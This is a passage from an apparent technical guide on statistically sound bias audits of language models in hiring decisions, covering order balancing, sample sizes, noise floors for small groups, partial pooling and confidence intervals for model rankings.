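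Yuan and Yuan (2026), in *Rotation Is Not Enough*, compared simple rotation with a Williams square for five models that judged four answers at a time. After averaging over the four prompts, rotation left between 6.0% and 10.8% of the variation caused by order, depending on the model, and a Williams square left between 3.3% and 7.7%. The Williams square did better for all five models and needed no extra prompts, though rotation alone removed most of the variation. With an odd number of groups, the same balance takes twice as many orders as there are groups. The tests had no demographic content, so they don't show how much either arrangement would change a bias score.

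The auditor also has to decide which résumés go into each prompt. Putting the same résumé in one prompt under four names reveals little. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested tied all the candidates in every such prompt, and did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In another part of *FairFund-Bench*, models divided $10,000 among claimants. The average racial gap was $36 when the requests were identical apart from the names and $121 when the requests also differed in content. Some of that increase may be noise, because the average ignores the direction of each gap and unequal splits vary more.

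A better design puts four different résumés in each prompt and also rotates the groups through them. Using each of the four orders above with each of four assignments of groups to résumés takes 16 prompts. Each group then appears in every combination of position and résumé exactly once, and no prompt contains two versions of the same résumé.

A repeating schedule can accidentally tie a group to particular résumés. If an auditor assigns four groups in turn while repeatedly going through 12 résumés, each résumé gets the same group every time because 12 is a multiple of 4. A similar mistake mismatched the applications in Vohra and Ravikiran's rewording test, where Black applicants had an apparent contrast of −0.32 points under one rewording. On the same applications, the estimated effect of the new wording was only −0.01. They then collected new data with every group assigned to each application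 equally often, and again found almost no effect.

The prompt should allow ties, and the auditor should count a tie as a difference of zero. Discarding ties inflates the average gap because it removes cases where the model treated the candidates equally. In the *FairFund-Bench* rankings of otherwise identical requests, counting ties as zero reduced the differences between groups by 7% for race and 14% for gender. The handling of ties also matters for comparing models, since five of the 14 never gave an invalid ranking but GPT-4o did so in almost 14% of cases.

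When a prompt contains two candidates, the auditor should run every pair in both orders. The auditor should also rotate labels such as "A" and "B" separately from positions, or leave them out. The report should give each model's signed position effect next to its demographic contrasts. In a two-candidate test, the position effect is the share of choices that went to the first candidate, minus 50%. A firm may reasonably reject a model with a large position effect even if it treats every group alike.

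### What averaging over orders leaves behind

A strong position effect can hide a demographic preference even in a balanced test. A model that always picks the first candidate selects every group equally often, so it would rank as perfectly unbiased. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested three older models on pairs of similar résumés, and one of them, GPT-4o-mini, came close to this case. When a man was paired with a woman, it picked the candidate in its favoured position 92.8% of the time and the woman 54.8% of the time.

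That preference for women could not have been much larger, though it may look small. Women held the favoured position in half the pairs, and the model chose the other position in only 7.2% of pairs. Even if it had chosen the woman every time she held the favoured position, and chosen the other position only when a woman held it, women would have won 57.2% of the comparisons. Another model with the same preference but a weaker position effect could show a larger gap and rank as more biased.

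Yin and colleagues suggest repeating each comparison at a higher temperature, which makes a model's answers more random. In their example, a model scores two options at 5.0 and 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. Without randomness, the first option always wins, so each option wins half the time when both orders are tested. If a random amount between −0.4 and +0.4 is added to the first option's score, the better option wins 37.5% of the time when it is second and 87.5% when it is first, or 62.5% overall. This can reveal a hidden preference, but a firm that runs the model at a low temperature will still get decisions based mainly on position. The auditor should also report the result at the firm's own setting.

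Averaging also fails to remove an interaction between position and group, which occurs when being listed first or last affects some groups more than others. Write the average score of group *i* in position *j* as

score = *m* + *gᵢ* + *pⱼ* + *hᵢⱼ*

where *m* is the overall mean, *gᵢ* the effect of the group, *pⱼ* the effect of the position and *hᵢⱼ* the additional effect of that group being in that position. A Latin square gives every group the same average of *pⱼ*, so this term cancels when the auditor subtracts one group's mean from another's. The average of *hᵢⱼ* can differ between groups, so it remains part of the contrast. Even if it averages to zero for every group, the gap between two groups still changes with position.

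F and G are two more invented models that score four applicants in each prompt. The table shows the mean score of Black applicants minus that of white applicants in the same position, in points.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model F | 0 | 0 | 0 | −8 | −2 |
| Model G | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |

G ranks as more biased than F in the balanced audit, which averages results as if every group were equally likely to appear in every position. That may not be true at the firm. If its software lists applicants by date and most of its Black applicants apply late, F may harm them more than G would.

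The effect of position can also depend on the candidates' quality. Yin and colleagues tested three models, which tended to pick the first résumé when both were strong and the second when both were weak. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first only at the highest of four quality levels. Pooling strong and weak résumés could make the position effect look close to zero even when it is large for each.

An auditor with enough data should therefore report each contrast separately for each position, and the position effect at each level of résumé quality. The firm can also shuffle the applicants before every request, so that the audit's average applies to its own system. An applicant's score would still depend on where the shuffle put them, unless the firm scored the applicants in several orders and averaged the results.

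## Allowing for small samples and for the number of groups

Balancing the order of the groups removes position effects from the average, but chance still makes the groups' results differ. Suppose a model's true selection rate is 50% for each of six groups, and the auditor has 24 independent cases per group. The standard error of each observed rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 24) = 0.102, so observed rates of 40% and 60% would both be unsurprising.

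The noise floor is the average bias score that this variation produces. The gap between two groups has a standard error of 0.102 × √2 = 0.144, and its average absolute size is √(2/π) × 0.144 = 0.115. With six groups, the gap between the highest and lowest rates averages 2.53 times the standard error of one group, or about 0.26. The highest rate would then be near 63% and the lowest near 37%, so a model that treats all six groups alike would typically have a lowest impact ratio of about 0.59, well below the four-fifths threshold.

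| No real disparity | 24 cases per group | 1,000 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of a group's rate | 0.102 | 0.016 |
| Expected gap between two groups | 0.115 | 0.018 |
| Expected range over six groups | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Typical lowest impact ratio | 0.59 | 0.92 |

These scores are too high because they drop the signs, so chance errors no longer cancel. Lum, Zhang and Bower proved this for several common scores in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), using Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average size of a noisy quantity is at least the size of its average. In their simulations, all six scores they examined, including the range, overstated the true disparity.

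Sampling noise inflates the measured gap most when the true gap is small. With 24 independent cases per group, a true gap of 5 points produces an average measured gap of 12.2 points, hardly more than the 11.5 expected with no true gap. A true gap of 20 points produces an average of 21.1. With so little data, ranking models by absolute gap can identify a severely biased one, but the order of the others is largely due to chance.

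### How many cases a comparison needs

An auditor can work out the sample size before collecting anything. To detect a given gap between two groups, the number of independent cases needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / gap²

where *p* is the selection rate. The 1.96 is the cut-off for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power). For a gap of 5 points and a rate of 50%, this is 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 cases per group. Detecting a 5-point difference between two models' gaps takes twice as many, about 3,140 per group for each model.

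Matched sets need far fewer cases, because the strength of each résumé cancels out of the gap. The share of sets in which the two versions get different answers replaces 2*p*(1 − *p*) in the formula. If the answers differ in 10% of sets, the auditor needs 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0025, or about 314 sets, instead of 1,570 cases per group. Comparing two models' gaps still usually takes about twice as many sets.

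The noise floor falls too. With 24 matched sets and answers that differ in 10% of pairs, the expected range over six groups is 0.12 instead of 0.26. The typical lowest impact ratio rises from 0.59 to 0.79, which is still below the four-fifths threshold.

Calling the model repeatedly with the same input averages out the randomness in its answers but gives no information about other résumés. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had about two billion data points, enough to make almost any difference statistically significant. It therefore averaged the results for each named entity before testing, so that the sample size was the number of entities. A résumé audit should likewise average the repeated answers for each résumé and use the number of résumés as the sample size.

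The number of names limits the sample in the same way. *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, used five names for each combination of race and gender. Adding more résumés with the same five names can't fully separate the effect of the group from the effect of those names.

*AgentFairBench* also gives guidance on dividing a budget between new cases and repeated calls. Its power simulations shift one group's scores by a fraction of the noise standard deviation, which measures how much a model's score varies across repeated calls with the same input. With two calls per version, 24 matched sets detect a shift of 0.8 standard deviations 98% of the time but a shift of 0.5 only 66% of the time. Using either 50 sets with two calls or 36 sets with three raises the detection rate for the smaller shift to 97%. The paper recommends 36 sets with three calls because the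 third call also gives a better estimate of the noise, although this option takes 108 calls per group instead of 100.

### When the reference group is small

An unusually high or low result for the reference group shifts every contrast with it by the same amount. Suppose an auditor has 24 independent cases for white men, the reference group, and 1,000 for each of five other groups, and the model treats all six alike. If white men's observed rate is 10 points too high by chance, the other five groups will all appear to be about 10 points worse off. These five gaps come from the same sampling error, so their agreement isn't strong evidence of bias.

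Having 1,000 cases in each of the other groups hardly makes the contrasts more precise. Each contrast has a standard error of 10.3 points, compared with 2.2 if white men, the baseline, also had 1,000 cases. The correlation between any two contrasts is 0.98, and it would still be 0.5 with equal group sizes because the contrasts share a baseline.

A matched audit gives every group the same number of cases, so it avoids the worst of this. An auditor who plans to compare five groups with one reference group can make the comparisons slightly more precise by collecting more answers for the reference group. If the answers are independent and the total number is fixed, the comparisons are most precise when the reference group has √5 (about 2.2) times as many answers as each other group.

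### How the range grows with the number of groups

Adding a group can widen the range but never narrow it, so a longer list of groups raises the noise floor. *AgentFairBench* shows by how much. Suppose the *k* groups' scores are random draws from the same distribution, and let *F*(*x*) be the chance that a score is at most *x*. The point *x* lies between the lowest and highest scores unless all *k* scores are on the same side of it. The chance that all are at or below it is *F*(*x*)ᵏ, and the chance that all are above it is (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ. Adding up over all points gives the expected range:

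E[*R*ₖ] = ∫ [1 − *F*(*x*)ᵏ − (1 − *F*(*x*))ᵏ] d*x*

For two groups, this is the expected absolute difference. For three, the range is always half the sum of the three pairwise differences, so its expected value is exactly 1.5 times the expected difference between two groups, whatever the distribution. Larger numbers of groups depend on the distribution:

| Groups | Expected range, in standard deviations (normal scores) | Relative to two groups | Same ratio for yes-or-no answers, 10% yes |
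|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 1.82 | 1.91 |
| 6 | 2.53 | 2.25 | 2.60 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 2.73 | 3.62 |

The last column concerns the share of matched sets in which at least one group gets a different answer from the others. This share grows even faster when "yes" is rare.

If two auditors test the same unbiased model, one with four groups and the other with ten, the second should expect a range about 50% larger. The number of groups can also make one attribute look worse than another, since chance alone tends to produce a larger range across 40 languages than across 15 age bands, even if each group has the same number of cases.

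An early draft of *AgentFairBench* made a related mistake. It divided the range across six groups by the difference between two identical calls, got a ratio of about 2.4, and reported substantial disparity. The table shows that noise alone would give a ratio of 2.25.

### Four models whose ranking came from noise

The corrected version compares the range over six groups with a noise floor for six groups. It builds the floor in four steps:

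1. Send each version of a profile to the model at least twice and record how far the repeated scores fall from their average.
2. For each profile, draw six of these deviations at random, scaled to that profile's own level of noise, and take their range.
3. Average these ranges over the profiles to get the spread expected if the group made no difference.
4. Divide the observed spread by the expected one. A ratio above 1 means the groups' scores differ by more than noise predicts.

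Correcting the faulty comparison reduced the number of combinations of model, task and prompt with a ratio above 1 from 32 to 10, out of 40. Most of those 10 came from Llama 3.1 8B, which often repeated its scores almost exactly, making the expected spread close to zero and the ratio unreliable. In one hiring condition, Llama's ratio was 17.24 even though its average spread was only 1.23 points out of 100.

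The spread also doesn't show whether the same groups consistently score higher, so *AgentFairBench* adds a permutation test. The test calculates each group's mean score over all the profiles and finds the range of those means. It then shuffles the group labels within each matched set, which preserves the matching, and recalculates the range. It repeats this 10,000 times. If the group makes no difference, the real labels are one more random arrangement, so the *p*-value is the share of arrangements with a range at least as large as the real one. The test can't use the average spread within sets, because shuffling the labels never changes a set's highest or lowest score.

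For hiring, the models scored 24 profiles from 0 to 100, with each profile presented under six combinations of race and gender. These results come from the prompt that told the models to decide directly, and the *p*-values are corrected for all 34 tests in the analysis. The spread expected from noise is the average spread divided by the published ratio.

| | Average spread | Expected from noise | Ratio | *p*-value |
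|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 11.55 | 11.8 | 0.98 | 1.000 |
| Sonnet | 5.62 | 5.8 | 0.97 | 0.003 |
| Fable | 4.17 | 4.4 | 0.95 | 0.781 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.02 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.005 |

No model's spread is larger than its noise predicts, and the models are in the same order in both columns. The raw spread makes Haiku look the most biased and Llama the least, with Haiku's score nearly six times Llama's, but this ranking reflects how much each model's scores vary when nothing changes. Part of that variation comes from the settings, since Llama ran at a temperature of zero, the least random setting, while the other three ran at settings the researchers could not control.

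The permutation test gives a different picture. Only Sonnet and Llama ordered the groups more consistently than chance would explain, although Llama had the smallest spread of the four. Two invented models, H and J, show how this can happen:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H, first résumé | 60 | 70 | 65 | 10 |
| Model H, second résumé | 70 | 65 | 60 | 10 |
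| Model H, third résumé | 65 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| **Model H, mean** | 65 | 65 | 65 | 10 |
| Model J, first résumé | 68 | 70 | 70 | 2 |
| Model J, second résumé | 58 | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Model J, third résumé | 73 | 75 | 75 | 2 |
| **Model J, mean** | 66.3 | 68.3 | 68.3 | 2 |

Model H's scores vary widely, but a different group scores lowest on each résumé, so the group means are equal. Model J always deducts 2 points from Group 1. Its spread is a fifth of H's, yet only J treats a group systematically worse. Averaging over many résumés removes random differences from the group means but not a consistent penalty.

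Llama's penalty was small, with 1.44 points between the highest and lowest group means. The results also don't show that Llama is more biased than Haiku, because a gap that small is only about 0.3 of Haiku's noise standard deviation, too little for 24 profiles to detect reliably. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Haiku's group means differed by 4.54 points, the largest gap in the study, but the corrected *p*-value was 0.087. Fable passed the test when the prompt asked it to simulate a panel discussion, so the list of models with a detectable bias also depends on the prompt.

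### Picking the highest or lowest group afterwards

In all four results that passed the permutation test, white men had the lowest mean score. But the test shows only that the groups' order is unlikely to be random, not which group differs from the rest. If an auditor picks out the lowest of six results, it is probably low partly by chance.

The same applies to the most favoured group. With six equally treated groups and 24 independent cases each, the highest observed rate averages 12.9 points above the true rate and 15.5 points above the mean of the other five groups. Using the most favoured group as the baseline therefore makes every other group look disadvantaged even when there is no bias. With 1,000 cases per group, this average gap falls to 2.4 points.

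It is also misleading to test the highest group against the lowest as if the auditor had chosen them in advance. If a model treated six groups equally, an ordinary test of the highest against the lowest at the 5% level would still find a significant difference about 37% of the time. The permutation test avoids this error because it picks the highest and lowest groups again after every shuffle.

To make a claim about a particular group, an auditor can use half of the résumés to choose the group and the other half to test the claim. *AgentFairBench* did something close to this when it added 12 hiring profiles after analysing the first 12. White men came last in both halves when the results were averaged over the models. The probability that a particular one of the six groups would come last in both halves by chance is 1 in 36, or about 3%. This is modest support, since both halves used the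 same names and the researchers had looked at many other results.

### Subtracting the noise from the score

Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance between groups as the bias score, because an auditor can calculate how much noise adds to it. If the groups' errors are independent, the observed variance is on average the true variance plus the mean squared standard error. Their correction subtracts the second part:

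corrected variance = observed variance − mean of the squared standard errors

If the result is negative, they set it to zero.

Suppose six groups have 24 independent applicants each, and a model selects 9, 11, 12, 12, 13 and 15 of them. The selection rates span 25 percentage points, and the lowest impact ratio is 9/15, or 0.60. The variance of the six rates is 0.0069, and their mean squared standard error is 0.0102. Subtracting the second from the first gives a negative number, so the corrected variance is set to zero. The rates vary no more than an unbiased model's would by chance, though this doesn't prove that the model is fair.

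In a matched audit, the auditor must subtract only the noise that differs between the versions of a résumé. With 24 matched sets and answers that differ in 10% of pairs, the variance to subtract is 0.0021, not 0.0104. Subtracting 0.0104 could hide real differences between groups whose standard deviation is as high as about 9 points.

Confidence intervals need a second correction. A common way to compute an interval is the bootstrap, which draws new samples at random from the existing data and recalculates the score each time. Each new sample contains the original noise, and the resampling adds more. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much noise from each bootstrap result. They simulated 100 groups of unequal size with real differences in accuracy and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true variance. It did so 10% of the time without correction, 60% with one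 correction, and 93% with two.

The correction also changed a conclusion about real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in American census records earned more than $50,000, and checked how often it recognised the high earners in each group. The uncorrected intervals showed clear differences by race and age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The smallest age group made up only 0.1% of the test data, so its rate was very uncertain.

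Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025) point out in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* that adding one case to a small group can also make its selection rate jump. A group of five, for example, can only have a rate of 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. Some measures may have no value. For instance, an auditor can't calculate the share of qualified applicants selected in a group with no qualified applicants.

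One proposal is to compare a small group's result with those of random samples of the same size from a reference group. If the reference group's rate is 75%, a group of 100 with a rate of 80% would score higher than about 90% of such samples, so its result would not be unusual. The test treats the reference group's rate as exact, so it is unreliable when that group is also small.

They also propose adjusting the small group's rate by adding imaginary cases, usually between 5 and 20, that follow the reference group's pattern. In their experiments with court and census data, this brought the estimates closer to the true values for all 15 measures tested. But the method also shrinks real gaps between the small group and the reference group. Adding 10 cases to a group of 5 removes two thirds of any real gap on average, while adding them to a group of 150 removes about 6%.

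### What each remedy costs the smallest groups

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines attributes. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the dataset's 32 combinations of race, age and gender have fewer than 25 patients. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) notes that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so even a large dataset has few people in most groups.

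Suppose a model selects 50% of cases from most groups but 30% from one group, for which the auditor has 24 independent cases. The table shows the average gap each remedy would give, assuming the 50% rate is known.

| Remedy | Average reported gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −20 points | 9.4 |
| Collect 1,000 cases | −20 | 1.4 |
| Add 10 imaginary cases | −14 | 6.6 |
| Merge with a group of 24 selected at 50% | −10 | 6.9 |
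| Partial pooling | −4 | 1.8 |
| Give every group the overall rate | 0 | Close to 0 |
| Drop the group | No result | No result |

Dropping small groups makes the scores more stable, but the auditor learns nothing about the people left out. Lum and colleagues warn that this can further marginalise already marginalised groups. Dropping a small group can also raise the ranking of a model whose worst results are for that group.

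**Merging small groups** into a category such as "other" keeps them in the data but can hide opposite results. If a model favours one small group by 10 points and disfavours another of the same size by 10, the merged group shows no gap. The most extreme form of merging gives every group the same overall rate. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026), a study of medical trials, simulated 25 subgroups and found that this approach produced large errors when the subgroups really differed. The 95% intervals for the worst-affected subgroup contained the true value only 2% to 39% of the time.

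**Partial pooling** moves each group's result towards the overall mean, and moves uncertain results further. One common version is

adjusted rate = overall mean + *w* × (group's rate − overall mean)

*w* = *v* / (*v* + *s*²)

where *v* is the true variance between groups and *s* is the standard error of the group's rate. If the groups' true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, a group with 24 cases keeps about 19% of its observed gap and a group with 1,000 cases keeps 91%. The auditor has to estimate *v* from the data, which is difficult with only a few groups.

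Estimating a small group's result partly from other groups' data, known as partial pooling, usually gives better estimates overall. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) found that a partial pooling model gave steadier results than raw rates when groups were small. Herlihy and colleagues compared several methods on diabetes data, including one that estimates a small group's result partly from larger groups that share one of its attributes. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80, for example, would draw on the results for Hispanic patients, women and people over 80. Most of the methods were far more accurate than raw rates for groups of 25 or fewer.

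Partial pooling improves estimates on average across groups, but it is least accurate for a small group that the model treats unusually badly. In the example above, it shrinks a 20-point gap to 4 points, with a small standard error that makes the wrong estimate look reliable. Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024) warn in *SureMap* that such estimates are biased towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is. They recommend examining confidence intervals as well. But a wide interval isn't evidence of equal treatment, as Herlihy and colleagues note, because the sample may simply have been too small.

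Partial pooling can also change how models rank. If two models have the same observed gap but one gives noisier answers, partial pooling shrinks the noisier model's gap more. That model then ranks as less biased only because its gap was measured less precisely. An auditor who uses partial pooling should publish the raw results alongside the adjusted ones.

Khodak and colleagues suggest that organisations using the same model share their summary results for each group. One firm's estimate for Black women can then borrow from other firms' results for Black women, not just from results for other groups. In a test that treated 50 American states and territories as separate users, this halved the typical error compared with using each one's own data, but made the estimates worse for two of them. The method understates a gap that affects a small group at only one firm.

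Adaptive sampling reduces the amount of data needed by choosing the most informative inputs. In *Audit Me If You Can*, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) train small models to imitate the answers collected so far, finding one with the largest possible gap between two groups and one with the smallest. They then send the real model the inputs on which these two models' answers differ most, and repeat the process until the two gaps are close.

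This method needed an average of 144 queries to estimate a hate speech detector's gap to within 0.02 of the true value, compared with 5,956 for ordinary sampling balanced across groups. To get within 0.05, it needed 80 instead of 452. The reduction was smaller in a test of how well GPT-4.1-mini recognised people's occupations from biographies, where the method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748 to get within 0.02, and 148 instead of 212 to get within 0.05. For the first 100 or so queries in that test, it was less accurate than ordinary sampling.

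Adaptive sampling can make it practical to test more groups, but each run compares only two groups and chooses from an existing pool of labelled examples, so it can't add examples for a group that has few. Training the imitation models also takes considerable computing power. When ranking models, the auditor would lose the benefit of testing them all on the same résumés, because the method would choose different inputs for each model.

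**Collecting more data** is the only remedy in the table that makes the estimate more precise without shrinking a real gap. It is often impossible with records of real applicants but possible with matched résumés, which can be cheap to test. A run of 1,080 *AgentFairBench* decisions on Claude Haiku 4.5 cost about $2.20 in August 2026.

Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 places in ranked lists to their hiring test, which cut the uncertainty in the estimated difference between Black and white applicants from about ±0.17 places to about ±0.05. They decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first result, so they reported it separately from the planned analysis. An auditor who keeps collecting data until a difference appears will eventually find one by chance, so it is safer to calculate the sample size needed to detect the smallest gap that matters and fix it in advance.

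## Testing which comparisons between models hold up

An auditor who has balanced the order of the groups and collected enough data still has to choose the groups, the baseline and the bias score, and another careful auditor might choose differently. Some pairs of models keep the same order under all of these choices. An auditor can find those pairs in four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, list every set of groups, baseline and bias score that a reasonable auditor could defend.
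2. Rank the models under each combination.
3. Resample the matched sets for all models together, to see how far chance could move each model.
4. Keep a comparison between two models only if its order holds in every combination and chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

This usually gives a partial ranking, in which some models are clearly more biased than others and the rest can't be put in order.

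### Listing the choices in advance

Researchers in other fields call this approach multiverse analysis. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running every defensible combination of choices and reporting all the results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) applied the idea to fairness measures, partly to prevent "fairness hacking", or picking the analysis that makes a system look fair.

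Suppose the warehouse firm's auditor would accept two sets of groups (the original four, or those plus Asian men and women), three baselines (the unnamed résumé, white men, or the average of the groups) and two ways of combining the contrasts (the mean absolute contrast or the root mean square). That gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. The range and the lowest impact ratio need no separate baseline, so using each with both sets of groups adds 4 more, for 16 in total. Once the auditor has answers for all six groups and the unnamed résumé, they can compute all 16 rankings without calling the models again.

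Choices that are reasonable separately may not be reasonable together. For example, Short and colleagues note that a strict rule for removing outliers may be fine in general but not in a small sample analysed with a complex model. In a bias audit, scoring a model by its range across groups is reasonable, and so is dividing applicants into 12 groups, but with 24 résumés per group, doing both would measure mostly noise.

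### Counting the pairs that reverse

Kendall's tau (τ) compares two rankings of the same models, one pair of models at a time. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead, and otherwise it reverses. Without ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − reversing pairs) / all pairs = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs that reverse)

so τ is 1 for identical rankings, 0 if half the pairs reverse and −1 if they all do. For the invented models A, B and C, the order from most to least biased was A, C, B against the neutral prompt and C, B, A on the range. Only B and C keep their order, so τ = (1 − 2) / 3 = −0.33. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties.

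With few models, tau moves in large steps. The five models that Berrayana and colleagues tested make ten pairs, so a single reversal lowers tau by 0.2. A firm choosing between two models needs to know which pairs reversed, and tau doesn't show that, so the auditor should also count the pairs that reverse at least once across the combinations.

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) calculated both measures for eight models. It turned 200 stereotyped statements into four kinds of task modelled on existing benchmarks, and scored each model by how often it chose the stereotyped answer. In one task the model picked the more natural of two sentences, and in another it answered a question about a situation. Tau between two tasks ranged from 0.43 (8 of the 28 pairs of models reversed) to 0.86 (2 reversed). Across all four tasks, nine pairs (32%) reversed at least once.

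Some of those nine reversals could be chance. Gemini 3 Flash and LLaMA-3 70B, for instance, were at most about a point apart in the two tasks where their order reversed. But for five pairs, the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero in at least one task and entirely below zero in another. GPT-5.4 scored 6.8 points lower than LLaMA-3 70B on the questions and 24 points higher on the sentences.

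Rewording a single task changed the ranking less. Gan and colleagues asked whether the models agreed with each statement, using five equivalent questions, and compared the ranking from each question with the ranking from all five pooled. Between 0% and 14% of model pairs switched order, although each model's score varied by 5 to 14 points across the questions. GPT-OSS 20B was the least biased on every question, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranged from third to sixth.

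An auditor can reduce this kind of reversal without collecting more data by spreading the answers over many prompt templates. With 200 answers per model, audits that used a single template put 20.6% of pairs of models in the opposite order from the average over 360 templates. Spreading the 200 answers over the templates at random cut this to 4.8%, and balancing them across 18 types of prompt did no better, at 5.5%. The samples came from the same 360 templates, so the test doesn't show that the ranking would hold for other prompts. In a matched audit, the auditor can vary the prompt's wording from one résumé to the next, as long as every version of a résumé gets the same wording for every model.

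### Rank intervals and tiers

Two models can keep the same order in all 16 combinations by chance, because all 16 use the same answers. The third step checks for this. The auditor draws résumés at random with replacement, keeping together every model's answers to all versions of each résumé, then recalculates the bias scores and ranks the models. Keeping the answers together preserves the matched sets and accounts for résumés that widen or narrow several models' gaps at once. The auditor repeats this process thousands of times. A model's rank interval is the span of ranks it holds in most of the repetitions.

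Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, used this method on leaderboards of model performance, including SWE-bench Verified, which had results for 173 models on 500 software engineering tasks as of February 2026. Two models tied for the lead, each solving 79.2% of the tasks. They came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed model did so in 26.4%. Both leaders had 80% rank intervals from 1st to 6th.

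Xu and colleagues then grouped the models into tiers. They went down the leaderboard from the top, adding each model to the current tier if at least one rank fell within its interval and the intervals of all the models already in the tier. Otherwise, they started a new tier. The top tier contained 13 models, all with intervals that included sixth place.

The size of a tier depends on the width of the intervals. The top tier had 15 models with 90% intervals, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%, so an auditor should choose the level in advance. Tier size also depends on what the auditor resamples. The 500 tasks came from 12 software projects, and when Xu and colleagues kept all the tasks from a project together in resampling, the top tier shrank to 4 models. They treat this as a stress test, because 12 projects are too few for a reliable estimate. An auditor who writes 200 résumés for only 12 jobs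 would likewise have too few jobs.

Xu and colleagues draw fewer tasks each time than the benchmark contains (*N* to the power 0.9 for a benchmark of *N* tasks, or 268 out of 500), because a full-sized draw tends to make accidental gaps between nearly equal models look real. For 200 résumés, the same rule gives 117.

The top score on a leaderboard tends to be too high, because the model that earned it probably benefited from chance as well as ability. Xu and colleagues estimate that the two leaders' scores were inflated by 0.9 points and that their true rate was about 78.3%. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the first-place score was inflated by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, and 12 of the benchmarks had more than one model in the top tier.

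They tested the correction by ranking the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top-ranked model's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. In a ranking by bias, the same effect makes the model ranked least biased look better than it is. A firm that picks the model with the lowest bias score should expect a somewhat higher score in a new audit.

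The theory behind the method covers scores that are averages over cases. The range and the mean absolute contrast are not averages of this kind, because the auditor averages over résumés before dropping the signs. For these two scores, the auditor should subtract the noise in every draw, as Lum and colleagues do, or resample the signed contrasts.

### Confidence intervals for pairs of models

Rank intervals from resampling can also be too narrow. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighbourhoods*, a study of rankings of places and countries, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2024) showed that when more than two items are nearly tied, intervals from the ordinary bootstrap contain the true rank less often than their stated confidence level. The problem worsens as the number of near-ties grows. Xu and colleagues use a modified bootstrap, but say that their intervals describe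 the resampled rankings and don't guarantee a confidence level for all the ranks at once.

Mogstad and colleagues instead start with the differences between items. In each resample, the auditor calculates how far each pair's difference is from its original value, in standard errors, and records the largest distance. The 95th percentile of these largest distances replaces the usual 1.96 in each pair's confidence interval. All the intervals then contain their true differences simultaneously about 95% of the time.

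An item's best possible rank is one more than the number of items certainly ahead of it, and its worst is the total number of items minus the number certainly behind it. One of Mogstad and colleagues' examples ranks five American commuting zones by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton came third. Its interval showed that it was below Linton and above Albany, but didn't separate it from Gordon or Jordan. With one zone certainly ahead and one certainly behind, Trenton's rank is between 2 and 4.

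Ignoring this uncertainty can affect real decisions. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods classified as high-mobility. The estimated mobility rates in those neighbourhoods were not statistically higher than in the others, so the families may not have moved to better places. A firm that only wants the least biased model can use the same method to list every model that the data don't rule out for first place.

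These intervals also show which pairs of models the auditor can put in order under one combination of choices. The fourth step requires the same order in all 16 combinations. This doesn't need a correction for running 16 tests. If X is not more biased than Y in at least one combination, the auditor can wrongly claim that it is more biased in all 16 only if the test for that combination gives a false positive, which happens at most 5% of the time with a 5% test.

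The number of pairs does need a correction. A simple and safe rule is to divide the 5% significance level equally among the pairs. In every combination, a difference must then be at least 2.4 standard errors from zero if there are three models (3 pairs), or 3.1 if there are eight (28 pairs). A real difference can therefore fail the test because its estimate is imprecise in a single combination.

### A condition that covers many combinations

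The auditor can sometimes settle a comparison without calculating every score. Let *xᵢ* be model X's mean result for group *i*, and *yᵢ* model Y's. Suppose X has at least as large a gap as Y between every pair of groups:

|*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| ≥ |*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*| for all *i* and *j*

Then X scores at least as high as Y on the range over any subset of the groups and on the mean absolute contrast with any group as the reference.

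**Proof for the range.** Take any subset, and let *i* and *j* be the groups in it with Y's highest and lowest results. Y's range is |*yᵢ* − *yⱼ*|, which is no larger than |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*|. X's range is at least |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| because both groups are in the subset, so it is at least as large as Y's.

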